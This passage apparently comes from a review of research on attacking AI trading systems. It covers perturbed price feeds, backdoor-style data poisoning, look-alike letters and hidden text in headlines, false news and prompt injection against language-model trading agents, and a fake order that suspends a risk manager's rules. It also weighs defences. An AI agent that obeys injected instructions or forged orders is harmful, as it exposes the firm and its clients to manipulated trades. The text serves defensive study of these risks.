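In a black-box test on IBM and Apple stock, changes prepared using one type of network made the other two forecast a rise 93 to 95% of the time. All three networks had the same training data and the same 17 input features, calculated by the same code. Nehemya and colleagues suggest that this shared code explains the result. The test is therefore good evidence that an attack on one trader's system would work on others running the same downloaded open-source program, but weak evidence that it would work across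 firms that build their systems separately.

### Whether the victims were realistic

The networks correctly predicted the direction of the price over the next five minutes 66 to 68% of the time, which Nehemya and colleagues describe as promising compared with other published models. That accuracy would be extraordinary in a real market. If a stock moves by 0.1% every five minutes, a trader who guesses the direction correctly 67% of the time gains an average of (0.67 − 0.33) × 0.1% = 0.034% per trade, or 0.024% after costs of 0.01%. With 78 trades a day for 250 days, reinvesting these gains would multiply the trader's money more than a hundredfold in a year. A small network using 25 minutes of past prices is unlikely to achieve this with large American shares, which are among the most heavily studied assets in the world.

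The way the researchers measured price movements may explain this result. The networks may have had to forecast whether the average price over the next five minutes would be above the average over the last five. In that case, even if one-minute prices moved completely at random, predicting that the trend of the last five minutes would continue would be right about 68% of the time. A price that has been rising usually ends the period above its average for that period, so the next average is likely to be higher. Traders couldn't profit from this, because they can't buy at a past average. This explanation is a guess, because Nehemya and colleagues write only that the networks forecast the movement at the end of the next five minutes and don't specify the starting price.

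If it is correct, the networks mostly extended the recent trend, and the attack only had to change that trend slightly. The success rate would then be a poor guide to how the attack would affect a firm whose model finds a real but much weaker signal in other data. Goldblum and colleagues' models beat guessing by one to four percentage points, which makes them more believable as trading models. The universal attacks on them succeeded far less often, though the two studies define success differently.

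### Prices that have already been sent

A trading model makes a new forecast every minute or more often, and successive forecasts share most of their data. At 10:25, a model that uses 25 minutes of prices takes in the prices from 10:01 to 10:25, and at 10:26 it takes in those from 10:02 to 10:26. The 10:25 price is last in the first window and second to last in the next. If a perturbation changes each position by a different amount, the attacker would have to alter that price by one amount at 10:25 and by another at 10:26, when the firm already has the first version.

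Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, found this flaw throughout earlier research on forecasting attacks. They don't single out Nehemya and colleagues, but the criticism seems to apply, because that attack adds the same 25-minute pattern to each separately chosen window. On a live feed, the pattern would line up with only one forecast in 25. Su and colleagues developed a method that makes a single change to the data at each moment, chosen to damage every forecast that uses that data. It worked better under this restriction than earlier methods, so requiring consistency makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it. The order-book simulation of Goldblum and colleagues partly avoids the problem, because an order stays in the book once the attacker has placed it.

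The attacker must also act without knowing later prices. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack for live data. The attack stores only limited history and alters the data when the model is confident and the expected error is largest. It changed fewer than 10% of time steps and raised the forecasting error to as much as 2.42 times its normal level. The method isn't specific to finance, and a larger error may not help a trader, who needs the forecast to be wrong in a particular direction.

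### Daily trading and newer forecasting models

Some researchers have studied how attacks affect trades as well as forecasts. Faghan, Piazza and colleagues (2020) attacked trading agents that learn by trial and error which trade to make. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2025), in *The Ephemeral Threat*, studied how a single false price affects a whole trading system. The attacker intercepts data between the broker and the system and changes one stock's price on one day, without knowing which day or what size of change would do the most harm.

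The project summary *SAMLAF* (Apruzzese and Rizvani, 2026) describes a trading system that used an LSTM to predict next-day prices for 38 stocks and made 25% in a two-year simulation without an attack. The researchers tried false prices on each of 666 simulated days, and more than 60% of these attempts reduced the final return. In the example shown, the forecast changed only slightly, but enough to alter one trade. This left the system with different holdings, which affected every later decision. The system still made a profit, but a smaller one than without the attack.

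The 60% is only somewhat better than chance, because a change that sent the portfolio down a different path at random would leave it worse off about half the time. The summary doesn't include the average loss. An attacker who wanted to sabotage a competitor might accept these odds, but someone trying to profit would also need to know which trade the system was going to make.

In *Targeted Manipulation*, Luszczynski (2025) trained N-HiTS, a more modern network, on 360 S&P 500 stocks to predict the next 20 days from the previous 100, then attacked it. The attack changes the forecast's slope rather than maximizing its error. With changes of up to 2% of each stock's median price, it doubled the forecast rise from 3.4 to 6.8 cents a day. The average error grew only from $2.15 to $2.26, so a firm that monitored the size of its errors could easily miss the attack. A standard attack raised the error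 to $3.38 but barely changed the slope, so it would be of little use to someone who wanted the victim to buy.

Even when the changes were limited to 0.5%, the slope rose by 30%. The attacker needs full access to the model. Luszczynski also computed the changes over 300 days of prices at once, so the attacker would have to know later prices when altering earlier ones. The experiment shows how sensitive the model is, but nobody could carry out the attack in this form on a live feed.

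Firms can now also use pretrained forecasters, large networks trained on many kinds of data that can forecast a new series without further training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested six of them in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, using eight data sets that included electricity use, weather and sales, but not market prices. An attacker with full access to the TimesFM model raised its errors by up to about 50 times, while one who could only query it raised them by up to about four times. The query-only attack hardly affected UniTS, a model trained on several tasks.

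Full access is a realistic assumption for many of these models, because their developers publish the weights. If a firm uses one unchanged, any attacker can practise on an exact copy without having to extract the model. Zhang and colleagues also found that the latest data points were the most vulnerable. An attacker on a live feed can change only these points, so having to leave old prices alone may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Longer histories made the models more accurate on clean data but more vulnerable to attack, and larger models were usually affected more by attacks that used their gradients.

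Trading agents built on language models often use price data too. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) warns that many accept data without verifying it, and that an agent with a corrupted feed can place wrong trades as fast as correct ones. An attacker without access to the feed can also target these agents through the news and posts they process.

### Poisoned price histories

An insider could poison the training data, for example by adding an unusual pattern of orders to 1% of the examples and labelling all of them "up". The model may learn to forecast a rise whenever the pattern appears but otherwise perform normally, so tests on clean data would not reveal the attack. The attacker could later trigger the forecast by placing real orders that form the pattern. A planted pattern might be particularly easy for a price model to learn because it always has the same label in the training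 data, while genuine market patterns predict the outcome only slightly better than chance.

Outsiders would find it difficult to poison the training data. A firm has plenty of time to buy the same price history from several vendors and compare the copies. A trader could plant the pattern in the true history by repeatedly placing the orders and then buying enough shares to raise the price, but this would cost money every time and leave a record at the exchange. Neither Goldblum and colleagues nor Nehemya and colleagues altered the training data, so their results don't show how much poisoning a price model could withstand.

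### Defences for price models

Filtering out altered data has worked badly as a defence. Nehemya and colleagues trained two detectors on examples of the same perturbation they later had to find, which is an unrealistic advantage. One failed to detect it. The other, a neural network, found more of the altered data but raised too many false alarms to be reliable, and both got worse over the following weeks. Luszczynski's detectors identified altered price series with 52 to 56% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Nehemya and colleagues suggest that detection requires modelling normal prices, which is nearly as hard as predicting them.

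Adversarial training weakens the attack but also makes the model much less accurate. When Nehemya and colleagues made altered examples 40% of the retraining data, the attack's success rate fell from more than 90% to about 70%, and the model's accuracy on clean data fell from almost 70% to just under 60%. Chance is near 50% for both figures, so retraining removed about half of the attack's effect and half of the model's advantage over guessing. In the earlier example, with costs of 0.01% per trade, a fall in accuracy from 67% to 59% would cut the profit per trade by two-thirds, from 0.024% to 0.008%, which few traders would accept to weaken an attack that may never happen.

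Comparing feeds from several brokers is simpler and more promising. If two feeds show $141.20 and a third shows $141.236, the firm can use the middle value and investigate the third. Nehemya and colleagues point out that extra feeds cost money and that honest feeds can disagree because of technical faults or delays. Short delays shouldn't matter much to a model that forecasts five minutes ahead. If the stock typically moves by 14 cents in five minutes, feeds that are a second apart would typically differ by less than a cent, well below the attack's 3.6 cents. A firm that trades within thousandths of a second can't wait for the slowest feed, but regulators can compare the records afterwards.

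None of this stops an attacker who places orders, because every honest feed would report them correctly. The firm has to make its model's inputs more expensive to manipulate. It could give less weight to orders far from the best price or placed only a moment ago, though this would discard some genuine information. It could also rely more on completed trades. Coletta and colleagues found that the balance between standing buy and sell orders was among the easiest inputs to exploit, while changing the balance of completed trades meant paying to buy shares and paying again to sell them.

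## Misleading language-model traders with false or hidden text

Some attackers target news-reading trading systems with hidden changes to a headline, which alter what the software receives but not what people see. Others publish false reports in ordinary text. Cleaning the data can remove much of the hidden text, but it doesn't reveal whether a readable report is true.

### Text that people cannot see

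In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (2026), Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov attacked a simulated system that traded ten large American stocks. Language models matched each headline to a company and scored the headline's tone from −1 (bad) to 1 (good). The system averaged each stock's scores over seven days, combined the average with a price forecast, and traded at the next day's opening if the resulting signal was strong enough. Over 14 months from February 2024, it returned 19.2% on $1 million, compared with 7.9% for a version that ignored news.

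In each trial, the attacker altered the headlines about one stock on one day, and the researchers reran the whole simulation. They repeated this for every stock and every day with news. The first attack replaced letters in the company's name with Cyrillic letters that look the same. People would not notice the change, but the software failed to match 99.1% of the 6,012 headlines to the right company, so it lost that day's news about the stock. The final return fell by 3.67 percentage points on average, with results ranging from a 17.7-point drop to a 4.58-point gain.

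The second attack added a phrase of bad news that web browsers don't display. It reversed the tone score of 65.6% of headlines and lowered the return in 77.3% of trials. The largest drop was 17.7 points, and the average over all trials was 3.18. The system still made a profit of about 1.5%, so its owner would have had no obvious reason to suspect an attack.

The main tests used FinBERT, a small language model trained on financial text. The researchers also tested nine other models, all released in August 2025 or earlier. The table shows some of the results.

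| Model | Headlines matched, no attack | Headlines matched, look-alike letters | Tone reversed by hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| O3 | 96.7% | 88.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.5% | 50.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 36.0% | 45.0% |
| FinGPT | 93.2% | 12.8% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.3% | 12.1% | 86.0% |
| FinBERT | 90.0% | 0.9% | 65.6% |

O3, an OpenAI reasoning model, often recognised the foreign letters and corrected them. The paper also reports how often the attacks changed each system's trades, but those figures may be unreliable. For all nine additional models, the share of days affected by look-alike letters equals the drop in matched headlines, to the decimal place. Separate measurements would be unlikely to match so exactly, because many days have several headlines. Hidden text also reversed the tone about as often for O3 as for GPT-4o mini (40% and 46%), yet it reportedly affected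 9% of days for O3 and 76% for GPT-4o mini.

Either attack requires someone who can control the headline, such as a dishonest editor or a person who intercepts the news on its way to the firm. Rizvani and colleagues asked 83 people in financial technology about the threat, and 27 replied. Twenty-four thought it somewhat or very realistic that manipulated news could mislead an AI system into a wrong trade, and 19 said that using AI to analyse news was at least somewhat common in their industry. But the question about wrong trades covered any manipulated news, not just these two attacks, and the answers are opinions rather than reports of attacks. Sixteen also said that data providers prepare the news their industry uses, so an altered headline might have to get past a vendor's checks.

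### How one altered day changes a year of trades

As Apruzzese and Rizvani found with false prices, one changed trade can affect all the later ones in a backtest, which replays a strategy on past prices. Averaging the tone of news over seven days also prolongs the effect of a single altered day. Suppose a stock's tone score is 0.6 every day until an attack lowers it to −0.9 for one day. The seven-day average falls to 0.39 and stays there for a week, which may be enough to stop a purchase. If the stock then rises by 20%, the system misses the gain and has less money for every later trade.

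The final loss therefore depends heavily on what the market did after the attack. One attack removed news and the other made it look bad, but they had the same worst case, in which the victim lost 17.7 points after the attacker altered headlines about Tesla on 28 February 2024. Both attacks probably changed the same trade, and later price movements determined the loss. The best result for look-alike letters came from headlines about Nvidia one day later. An attacker could not have known in advance which day would do the most damage, or whether the victim would lose at all.

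With look-alike letters, the return changed by an average of 4.46 points, counting rises and falls alike, and the average net loss was 3.67 points, so losses still outweighed gains by about ten to one. The news may have been that valuable, or the clean run may have been lucky, in which case almost any change would have made it worse. Thousands of trials don't settle which, because they all replay the same 14 months. Rerunning the simulation with harmless changes, such as starting a day later, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

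The same sensitivity undermines comparisons between models. Without an attack, the ten versions of the system returned between 15.2% and 19.5%, a range no wider than the average effect of altering one stock's headlines on one day. Differences this small are weak evidence for Rizvani and colleagues' conclusion that models built for finance earn more.

### False news in plain sight

Wang and Saxena used visible text to attack an agent built on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and told to follow price trends. In about 10,000 decisions on 15 American stocks, false information (information injection) changed the agent's action or number of shares in 62% of runs, and injected instructions (prompt injection) did so in 14%. Without any attack, the agent made the same decision in all 150 repeat runs, so random variation can't explain the difference.

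The gap is large, but its size depends on which attacks the researchers chose. A quarter of the prompt injections tried to misuse tools that the agent didn't have, and the success rate for the rest is 16%. One of the five types of false information also told the agent to base its decision on that information alone, which makes it partly a prompt injection. Excluding that type raises the success rate for false information to 64%.

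The injected instructions were also fixed and generic. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites tests outside trading in which attackers adapted their instructions and succeeded 63% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 93% against Gemini 3 Pro. A trading agent's resistance to generic instructions is therefore weak evidence that it resists prompt injection in general.

The main test of false information used 25 fixed texts on 15 stocks, with ten repeats each, for a total of 3,750 runs. All runs used the same trading day. The repeats gave nearly identical answers, so the evidence is closer to 375 cases.

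### Conditions for success

A fake panel of technical indicators changed the agent's decision in 91% of runs where it would otherwise have held, but in only 12% where it was about to buy. When the agent was about to buy, the genuine indicators already supported the purchase, and the false ones rarely outweighed them. False reports of specific events worked in both situations, changing the decision in 69% of runs where the agent would have held and 100% where it would have bought. Two short reports of misconduct by executives changed the decision on all 15 stocks every time.

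The attacks' success rate also varied by stock, from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon, a wider gap than the one between the most and least effective types of false information. On average, attacks succeeded 68% of the time on the ten stocks the agent had planned to hold and 48% of the time on the five it had planned to buy. Since the agent had only one plan for each stock that day, the test can't fully separate the effect of the company from the effect of the plan.

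Counting any change of decision as a success can hide what an agent would do with shares it already owns. A false report of a regulator's investigation succeeded only 29% of the time in this study, where most agents had no shares to sell. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, three newer models each held 300 shares when they received a similar report. Two sold every time and the third sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole position.

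There is limited evidence that credibility cues affect whether a false report misleads a model. In five repeats on a single stock, removing either the named source or the urgent wording from one false report reduced its success rate from 100% to zero, although the claim stayed the same. However, the models in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* sold in response to an investigation report that named no source.

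Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, found that the publisher's name made no difference either. They planted invented articles in the news archive used by AI systems that estimate the chance of future events. The articles raised the estimates by about 21 percentage points whether their label named a major news agency or an obscure website. These systems used small models and full-length articles, so credibility cues may matter only for some models and formats.

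The false report still changed every decision when Wang and Saxena added up to 240 other headlines, but those headlines were general market commentary and none contradicted the report. A more cautious trading policy was a better defense, reducing the attack's average success rate on five stocks from 70% to 28%.

Changing an agent's trade is easier than making the victim lose money. In a two-month backtest on six stocks, one false news item increased the final balance of a $10,000 account on average, by $30 if the news was good and $125 if it was bad. False good news every day raised the final balance by $1,309 on average, mostly because of one stock, while false bad news every day lowered it by $309. The attacker could make an agent place an order of about $16,000, partly with borrowed money, but whether the order made money depended on how the market moved. Such orders matter more when many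 agents place them at once.

### Larger and newer models

The next table shows how often five of the strongest texts changed the decisions of three OpenAI models on five stocks. Two of the texts count twice in the overall figure because they reported false events.

| Model | False event | Vague change of mood | Fake indicators | Fake agreement between sources | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
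| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

Wang and Saxena conclude from the overall figures that GPT-5's ability to reason is no defence. But GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4o at resisting false events, the most effective attack in the main test, and much worse at resisting fake indicators. Some of GPT-5's 45% may also be ordinary variation. They couldn't reduce the randomness in its answers, so they took the majority of three runs as its normal decision. They did 150 repeat runs without an attack, but only for GPT-4o mini.

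In these tests, the false text came at the end of the news under a label that marked it as adversarial. The researchers then presented 12 false reports as ordinary headlines at the top of the feed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision in tests with the labelled text, but it did so in 46% of runs with the false headlines. The rate rose from 34% to 60% for GPT-4o mini and from 67% to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and stayed at 70% for GPT-4.1 mini.

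Claude's perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle false news in practice, because a real attacker would not add a warning. The test changed the text's position as well as its label, so either change could have contributed. The main result of 62% also comes from labelled text and is probably too low for GPT-4o mini.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tested three newer models on two old hoaxes about explosions, including the 2013 Associated Press hoax. GPT-5.6 Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions and usually replied that the news needed confirming, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold at least 90% of the time. But all three sold every time when given a fake company press release.

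Tests that reuse famous hoaxes can also make a model look safer than it is, because it may recognise an old hoax without being any better at judging a new one. Gemini sold in 28% of decisions when the Associated Press hoax included Barack Obama's name, and often identified it as the 2013 incident. It sold in 96% when "the President" replaced the name.

### Altering real news and tweets

An attacker can make small changes to a real report instead of inventing one. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that changes figures, causes or emphasis in real news, discards versions that look suspicious, and favours the types of change that have worked before. In a test on a Bitcoin trading agent over 60 days in 2023, about 69% of the news items the agent retrieved were planted, and its decision changed on 16 days (26.67%).

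This is far below 62%, even though the attacker had more access. The software received feedback on the agent's decisions and returns, and altered the agent's instructions to encourage habits such as overconfidence. Someone who can only publish news could do neither. Without the altered instructions, the attack changed 14 decisions. The two studies used different agents and assets, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the lower rate may also reflect the need to stay close to real news.

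The attack lowered the agent's return only slightly, from 23.5% to 22.3%. Three other methods that Liu and colleagues tested changed fewer decisions and raised the return to between 40% and 53%. As in the stock backtests, changing the agent's decisions did not necessarily make them worse.

Tweet-based stock predictors that predate today's large language models had a similar weakness. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked three of them in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, using data on 88 stocks from 2014 to 2016. The attacker copied a relevant tweet, replaced one word with a near-synonym and posted the result as a quote tweet. This reversed 12 to 20% of predictions that had been correct, depending on the predictor and the method of choosing the word. Random word changes reversed 5 to 12%, so part of the effect came from adding another tweet.

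In a two-year simulation, the attack cost an investor who started with $10,000 an extra $3,200, though the strategy seems to have lost money even without it. The attacker needed access to the predictor's internals to calculate which word to use. An agent built on a large language model is easier to attack in this respect, because a plausible false claim can work without that calculation.

### Cleaning the text

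Text normalisation converts look-alike characters to a standard form before the model receives them. Rizvani and colleagues wrote a small program that reversed their own letter substitutions every time, in under a tenth of a second per headline. The program doesn't cover every look-alike, and replacing every suspicious symbol would damage some legitimate headlines. A firm could instead set aside any headline whose company name mixes alphabets and have a person check it.

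A firm can detect hidden text by comparing what a web page displays with what the firm's software extracts from it. Many systems skip this step. Of four popular programs for collecting web pages, only one removed some hidden text, and none normalised characters. The three trading platforms the researchers examined also did little or no cleaning. These are ordinary software faults, and fixing them costs far less than retraining a model.

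### Why a text filter cannot recognise a false report

After cleaning, a false report can have the same words, style and structure as a true one. A filter that reads only the text can use it to update the odds that the report is false:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(text | false) ÷ P(text | true)

If attackers copy genuine breaking news well enough, the same text is equally likely to appear in a true report or a false one, so a filter cannot use the text to tell them apart. Suppose 1,000 urgent reports arrive in a year and 10 are false. A filter strict enough to block 8 of the false ones would also block about 792 of the 990 true ones. Wang and Saxena therefore want researchers to report how much genuine news a defence blocks as well as how many attacks it stops.

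Fake articles can be detected if the attacker is careless. Lu and Zhang found that another language model could predict the words of their AI-written articles unusually well. A filter based on this removed all of the articles while blocking 5% of genuine news. After Lu and Zhang made a simple change to how they generated the articles, the filter caught only 31%, and the rest still reversed 67% of the forecasts they could have reversed. Even a perfect detector of AI writing would not show whether a report was true, and it would also flag articles from honest publishers that use AI.

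Comparing the report with market data checks it against evidence from outside the text. When Liu and colleagues gave their agent a summary of recent price patterns, the attack changed 11 decisions instead of 16, but with only 60 decisions, this difference could easily be chance. Past prices are also a poor check on surprising news, because last month's prices may show no sign of a chief executive's arrest even if it really happened.

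### Checking the source and limiting the trade

A list of approved publishers works only if attackers can't forge the publishers' names. In tests by Lu and Zhang, such a list blocked articles from unknown websites, but when the researchers relabelled the same articles with approved names, the attack worked as well as it had without the list. Digital signatures would prevent this forgery. But a signature proves only who sent a report, so it wouldn't stop a false statement sent from a hacked account or a fake press release that an honest news service accepts. An agent that waited for signed company filings would also miss true stories that journalists report first.

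Independent confirmation is stronger because the attacker has to deceive a second source. If each of two sources carries a given false story 5% of the time, and they check it separately, both will carry it 0.25% of the time. If the second copies the first, both will carry it 5% of the time. Counting reports isn't enough, since one attacker can publish several. In the main test by Wang and Saxena, text that claimed agreement among several sources succeeded 62% of the time.

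Lu and Zhang also had a model make a separate forecast from each article and took the median. Of the forecasts that could have been reversed, 18% were reversed with one planted article, close to the 12 to 13% that changed by chance. With five planted articles, 52% were reversed, because the false articles often outnumbered the genuine ones. A stricter test of relevance made matters worse, because the planted articles fitted the question so well that they made up an average of 3.7 of the 5 articles kept, compared with 4.1 of 10 under the looser test.

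Waiting for confirmation costs money when the news is true. Suppose an agent that waits loses 3% on a true report, because the price falls in the meantime, while one that sells at once loses 2% on a false report, because it has to buy back at a higher price. Waiting is then better only if more than 60% of such reports are false. For a slow agent, faster traders may already have caused most of the fall, so waiting might cost only another 0.6%. Waiting is then better if more than 23% are false. Many language-model traders are slow. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* timed TradingAgents, a popular open-source system, at more than four minutes per decision.

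None of the 15 published designs in that review records where its news came from or requires a second source. A position cap can let an agent make a small trade on an unconfirmed report at once and a larger one after confirmation. If the agent that placed a $16,000 order could commit only $2,000 to an unconfirmed report, a 5% move against it would cost $100 instead of $800.

Wang and Saxena propose caps that tighten as the evidence gets weaker, but didn't test them. A cap would have to cover all unconfirmed reports together, or an attacker could get around it by publishing several. It would also have to be enforced in ordinary code that the language model can't override. None of the seven open-source systems reviewed in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* enforces such a limit outside the model.

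## Attacks on trading systems made of several AI agents

The agents in the previous section read the news and traded alone. Other systems divide the decision among several language-model agents, roughly as a trading firm divides it among employees. A false report then has to influence several agents before it causes a trade. Experiments suggest that this often protects the system, but how much depends on what each agent can read and which one makes the final decision.

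### One false article, stage by stage

*TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system. Four analyst agents write separate reports on company accounts, social media, news and price patterns. One researcher agent then argues for buying and another against, and a facilitator picks the stronger case. A trader agent proposes an order. Three risk agents (one bold, one neutral and one cautious) discuss it, and a fund manager agent adjusts and approves it.

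Suppose the system owns shares in a chipmaker, and someone publishes a false story that the company has lost its largest customer. The news analyst reads it alongside nine genuine articles and reports that the loss threatens revenue. The later agents see only this report, so they don't know that the story came from an obscure website unless the analyst mentions it. The researcher who argues against the stock builds its case on the lost customer. The other researcher replies that sales have been growing, which is true but doesn't contradict the story. The facilitator sides with the first researcher, the trader proposes a sale, and the cautious risk agent supports it because selling reduces risk. The fund manager then approves the sale, even though none of the agents has obtained any new evidence about the claim.

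The story could also fail if the other three analysts report good news, because the facilitator may decide that one bad report doesn't outweigh three good ones.

### Attacks matched to each role

Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, attacked a system based on this design. It was built on GPT-4.1, and a risk manager made the final decision. They tested it on Bitcoin and the shares of Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla over 61 trading days in the first quarter of 2026, or 305 asset-days. An attack succeeded if it changed the decision to the one the attacker wanted. Days on which the system would have made that decision anyway didn't count.

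| Attack | Access | Success, aiming for a sale | Success, aiming for a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| False stories replace a tenth of the news articles | Public text | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| A tenth of social posts contain instructions to the AI | Public text | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| One researcher argues for the attacker's choice regardless of the evidence | Inside | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| The trader gets a new goal, to do the opposite of what the analysis suggests | Inside | 18.0% | 13.8% |
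| The risk manager receives a fake order suspending the risk rules | Inside | 95.5% | 98.9% |

The fake order specified which decision the risk manager should make, and no other agent could overrule that decision, so the last row doesn't show that risk managers are easier to fool than other agents. The attack on the trader may have failed so often because a working risk manager still reviewed the trader's proposals, though Na and colleagues did not test this explanation.

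Replacing more of the news with false articles brought diminishing returns. In attacks meant to make the system buy, raising the false share from 10% to 40% increased the success rate from 19% to 28%, but raising it to 80% increased the rate only to 31%. The other analyst agents still received genuine data.

The 20% figure for false news is an average of very different cases. Attacks meant to make the system buy succeeded on 55% of the Microsoft days counted but only 5% of the Tesla days, because the system was so negative about Tesla that it never chose to buy it without an attack. The test also gave the attacker slightly too much power by removing a genuine article, which someone who publishes a false one can't do. Some of the successes may also be ordinary variation in the system's decisions. The researchers repeated the attacks on 50 asset-days but compared them with the original decisions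 each time, so the results don't show how many decisions would have changed without an attack.

### Why changed decisions did not track losses

Na and colleagues also put one changed decision at a time into a simulated $100,000 account and measured the effect on its final balance. Attacks on the risk manager lowered the balance by an average of $43 per attempt. The persuasive researcher lowered it by $60, although it succeeded only about half as often. False news raised the balance by $4 on average, and the attack on the trader raised it by $40.

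Many of the changed decisions had no effect because the account was always either fully invested or entirely in cash. It could not buy more when invested or sell anything when in cash. For every attack except the one on the trader, the median successful attempt left the final balance unchanged.

When a changed decision did lead to a different position, the gain or loss depended on how the price then moved, as it had for single agents. If the price rises by 1% the next day, a forced purchase earns about $1,000 and a forced sale misses a gain of about $1,000. The published figures average attacks in both directions, so these gains and losses partly cancel out. This makes the figures a poor guide to the damage from a campaign in one direction, or to the profit of an attacker who took a position beforehand.

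The victim's return can be misleading, as a longer campaign shows. In a version where three analysts voted, the system beat holding the five assets by 12.3 percentage points without an attack, but by only 0.3 points when false news kept pushing it to buy. Without the attack, it chose to buy on only 11 of the 305 asset-days, so it probably spent most of the quarter in cash while prices fell. The attack made it behave more like an investor who held the assets throughout, so in a rising market the same attack might have made money for the victim.

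### Chains, debates and aggregators

Wang and Saxena gave the same false texts to a single agent and to three kinds of team. In the first team, a chain, a news analyst reported to a risk evaluator, which reported to a trader. In the second, three analysts reported to an aggregator, which wrote one assessment for the trader. In the third, a debate, three analysts exchanged views over two rounds and the trader read the whole discussion. The trader had the same instructions in every case. The table shows how often each type of text changed the trader's action, based on eight stocks and 200 attacked runs per team.

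| Arrangement | False event | Vague change of mood | Selected evidence | Fake indicators | Fake agreement between sources | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 100% | 38% | 62% | 88% | 88% | 75% |
| Debate | 100% | 20% | 88% | 78% | 88% | 74% |
| Chain | 12% | 3% | 47% | 28% | 53% | 28% |
| Aggregator | 12% | 0% | 20% | 3% | 10% | 9% |

In every attacked run of all three teams, parts of the false text appeared in the output of an agent upstream of the trader. The aggregator did not filter the text out, but it weighed the claim against the real indicators and the other analysts' views, and the trader seldom acted on the cautious summary it received. In the debate, the analysts repeated the claim to each other until the trader saw three analysts who seemed to agree. Their agreement added no evidence, because all three had read the same false text.

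A team could also resist false news by never trading, so Wang and Saxena compared each team's decisions under attack with its own decisions without one. The averages rose slightly, to 10% for the aggregator, 31% for the chain and 84% for the debate. Without an attack, the aggregator team made the same eight decisions as the single agent, but only one was a trade, so this is weak evidence that the team isn't simply passive. They also did not test whether it would act on an equally dramatic report that was true.

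### Whether the two studies agree

Na and colleagues compared four arrangements of three analyst agents, which covered prices, social media and news. They corrupted one analyst at a time. The analysts voted, revised their reports after reading each other's, worked in a chain, or reported directly to a central decision agent. The next table gives the success rates for GPT-4.1.

| Arrangement | False news, sale | False news, purchase | Price analyst's goal changed, sale | Price analyst's goal changed, purchase |
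|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.7% | 44.2% | 0.3% | 9.5% |
| Revised reports | 1.7% | 14.2% | 7.4% | 45.1% |
| Chain | 5.2% | 41.6% | 24.0% | 57.8% |
| Central agent | 5.6% | 23.6% | 55.7% | 61.6% |

The two studies tested different attacks, which may help explain why central aggregation was the safest arrangement in Wang and Saxena's study and often the weakest in Na and colleagues'. Na and colleagues' central agent did worst when the price analyst's goal was changed, an inside attack that Wang and Saxena did not try. Against false news alone, its rates of 5.6% and 23.6% were not far from Wang and Saxena's 9%, and it did about as well as the chain or better. The systems' designs may also matter, because Na and colleagues' central agent both combined the reports and made the decision, while Wang and Saxena's aggregator passed its assessment to a separate trader with its own rules.

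The two studies don't conflict on voting, because the debate in Wang and Saxena's test had no binding vote. In Na and colleagues' test, voting nearly always blocked false news meant to trigger a sale, but often failed to block false news meant to trigger a purchase. Suppose a false article always produces one vote to buy, and the attack succeeds if at least one of the other two analysts also votes to buy. If each does so on a quarter of days, independently of the other, the attack succeeds on 1 − 0.75² ≈ 44% of days. If each votes to sell on only 1% of days, an equivalent attack aimed at a sale succeeds about 2% of the time. In the experiment, at least one uncorrupted analyst was already voting to buy on 44.6% of the days that counted, almost exactly the attack's success rate.

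Corrupting two of the three analysts raised the success rate for purchases to 69%. A single article might have the same effect in a system whose analysts all read the same news feed.

The ranking also changes with the model. With Qwen3, false news meant to trigger a sale worked best when analysts revised their reports (29%), perhaps because they copied the story from each other. Teams still resisted attacks better than single agents. Attacks meant to trigger a purchase succeeded on average 29 to 48% of the time against GPT-4.1 teams and 70% against a single agent. The gap was smaller for Qwen3, at 60 to 82% for teams and 88% for a single agent.

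### A month of negative social posts

Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, measured how far false posts spread through a team of AI agents. They simulated trading in Apple shares during November 2021 with agents built on GPT-4o mini. Three analyst agents covered social media, news and company accounts, and reported to a coordinator. The attacker's posts were always negative and made up 15% to 75% of the posts the social-media analyst read.

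The coordinator's forecast moved about half as far as the analyst's when 15% of the posts were false, and 42% as far when 75% were. The attack lowered the month's return by 0.6 percentage points at the lowest share of false posts, 3.2 points when 30% were false, and 4.4 points at the highest share. A single agent's return fell by between 5.2 and 6.2 points.

Two other designs never lost more than 1.3 points. One had separate coordinators for the positive and negative evidence. The other had three coordinators, each comparing a different pair of sources, and a fourth that combined their outputs and gave less weight to outliers. The designs ranked similarly with a second model.

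One stock over one month is too little data for fine comparisons. When the researchers added posts with random opinions, which should have had no consistent effect, the return rose by 0.9 to 2.3 points. That change is smaller than the gap between a single agent and the best teams, but not smaller than the gap between the two best designs. Apple's shares also rose by about 10% that month, so an agent that believed the negative posts missed a gain, whereas in a falling market the same posts could have saved it money.

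### False memories and false holdings

An insider can change the system's record of what it owns instead of the news. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two agents, one that chose its own tools and one that followed fixed stages. Neither was a team like those above, but a team that shares one account record would have the same weakness, and every member would rely on the same false figures. Each agent started with $5,000 and traded about 100 Nasdaq stocks in a simulation of one October, without fees.

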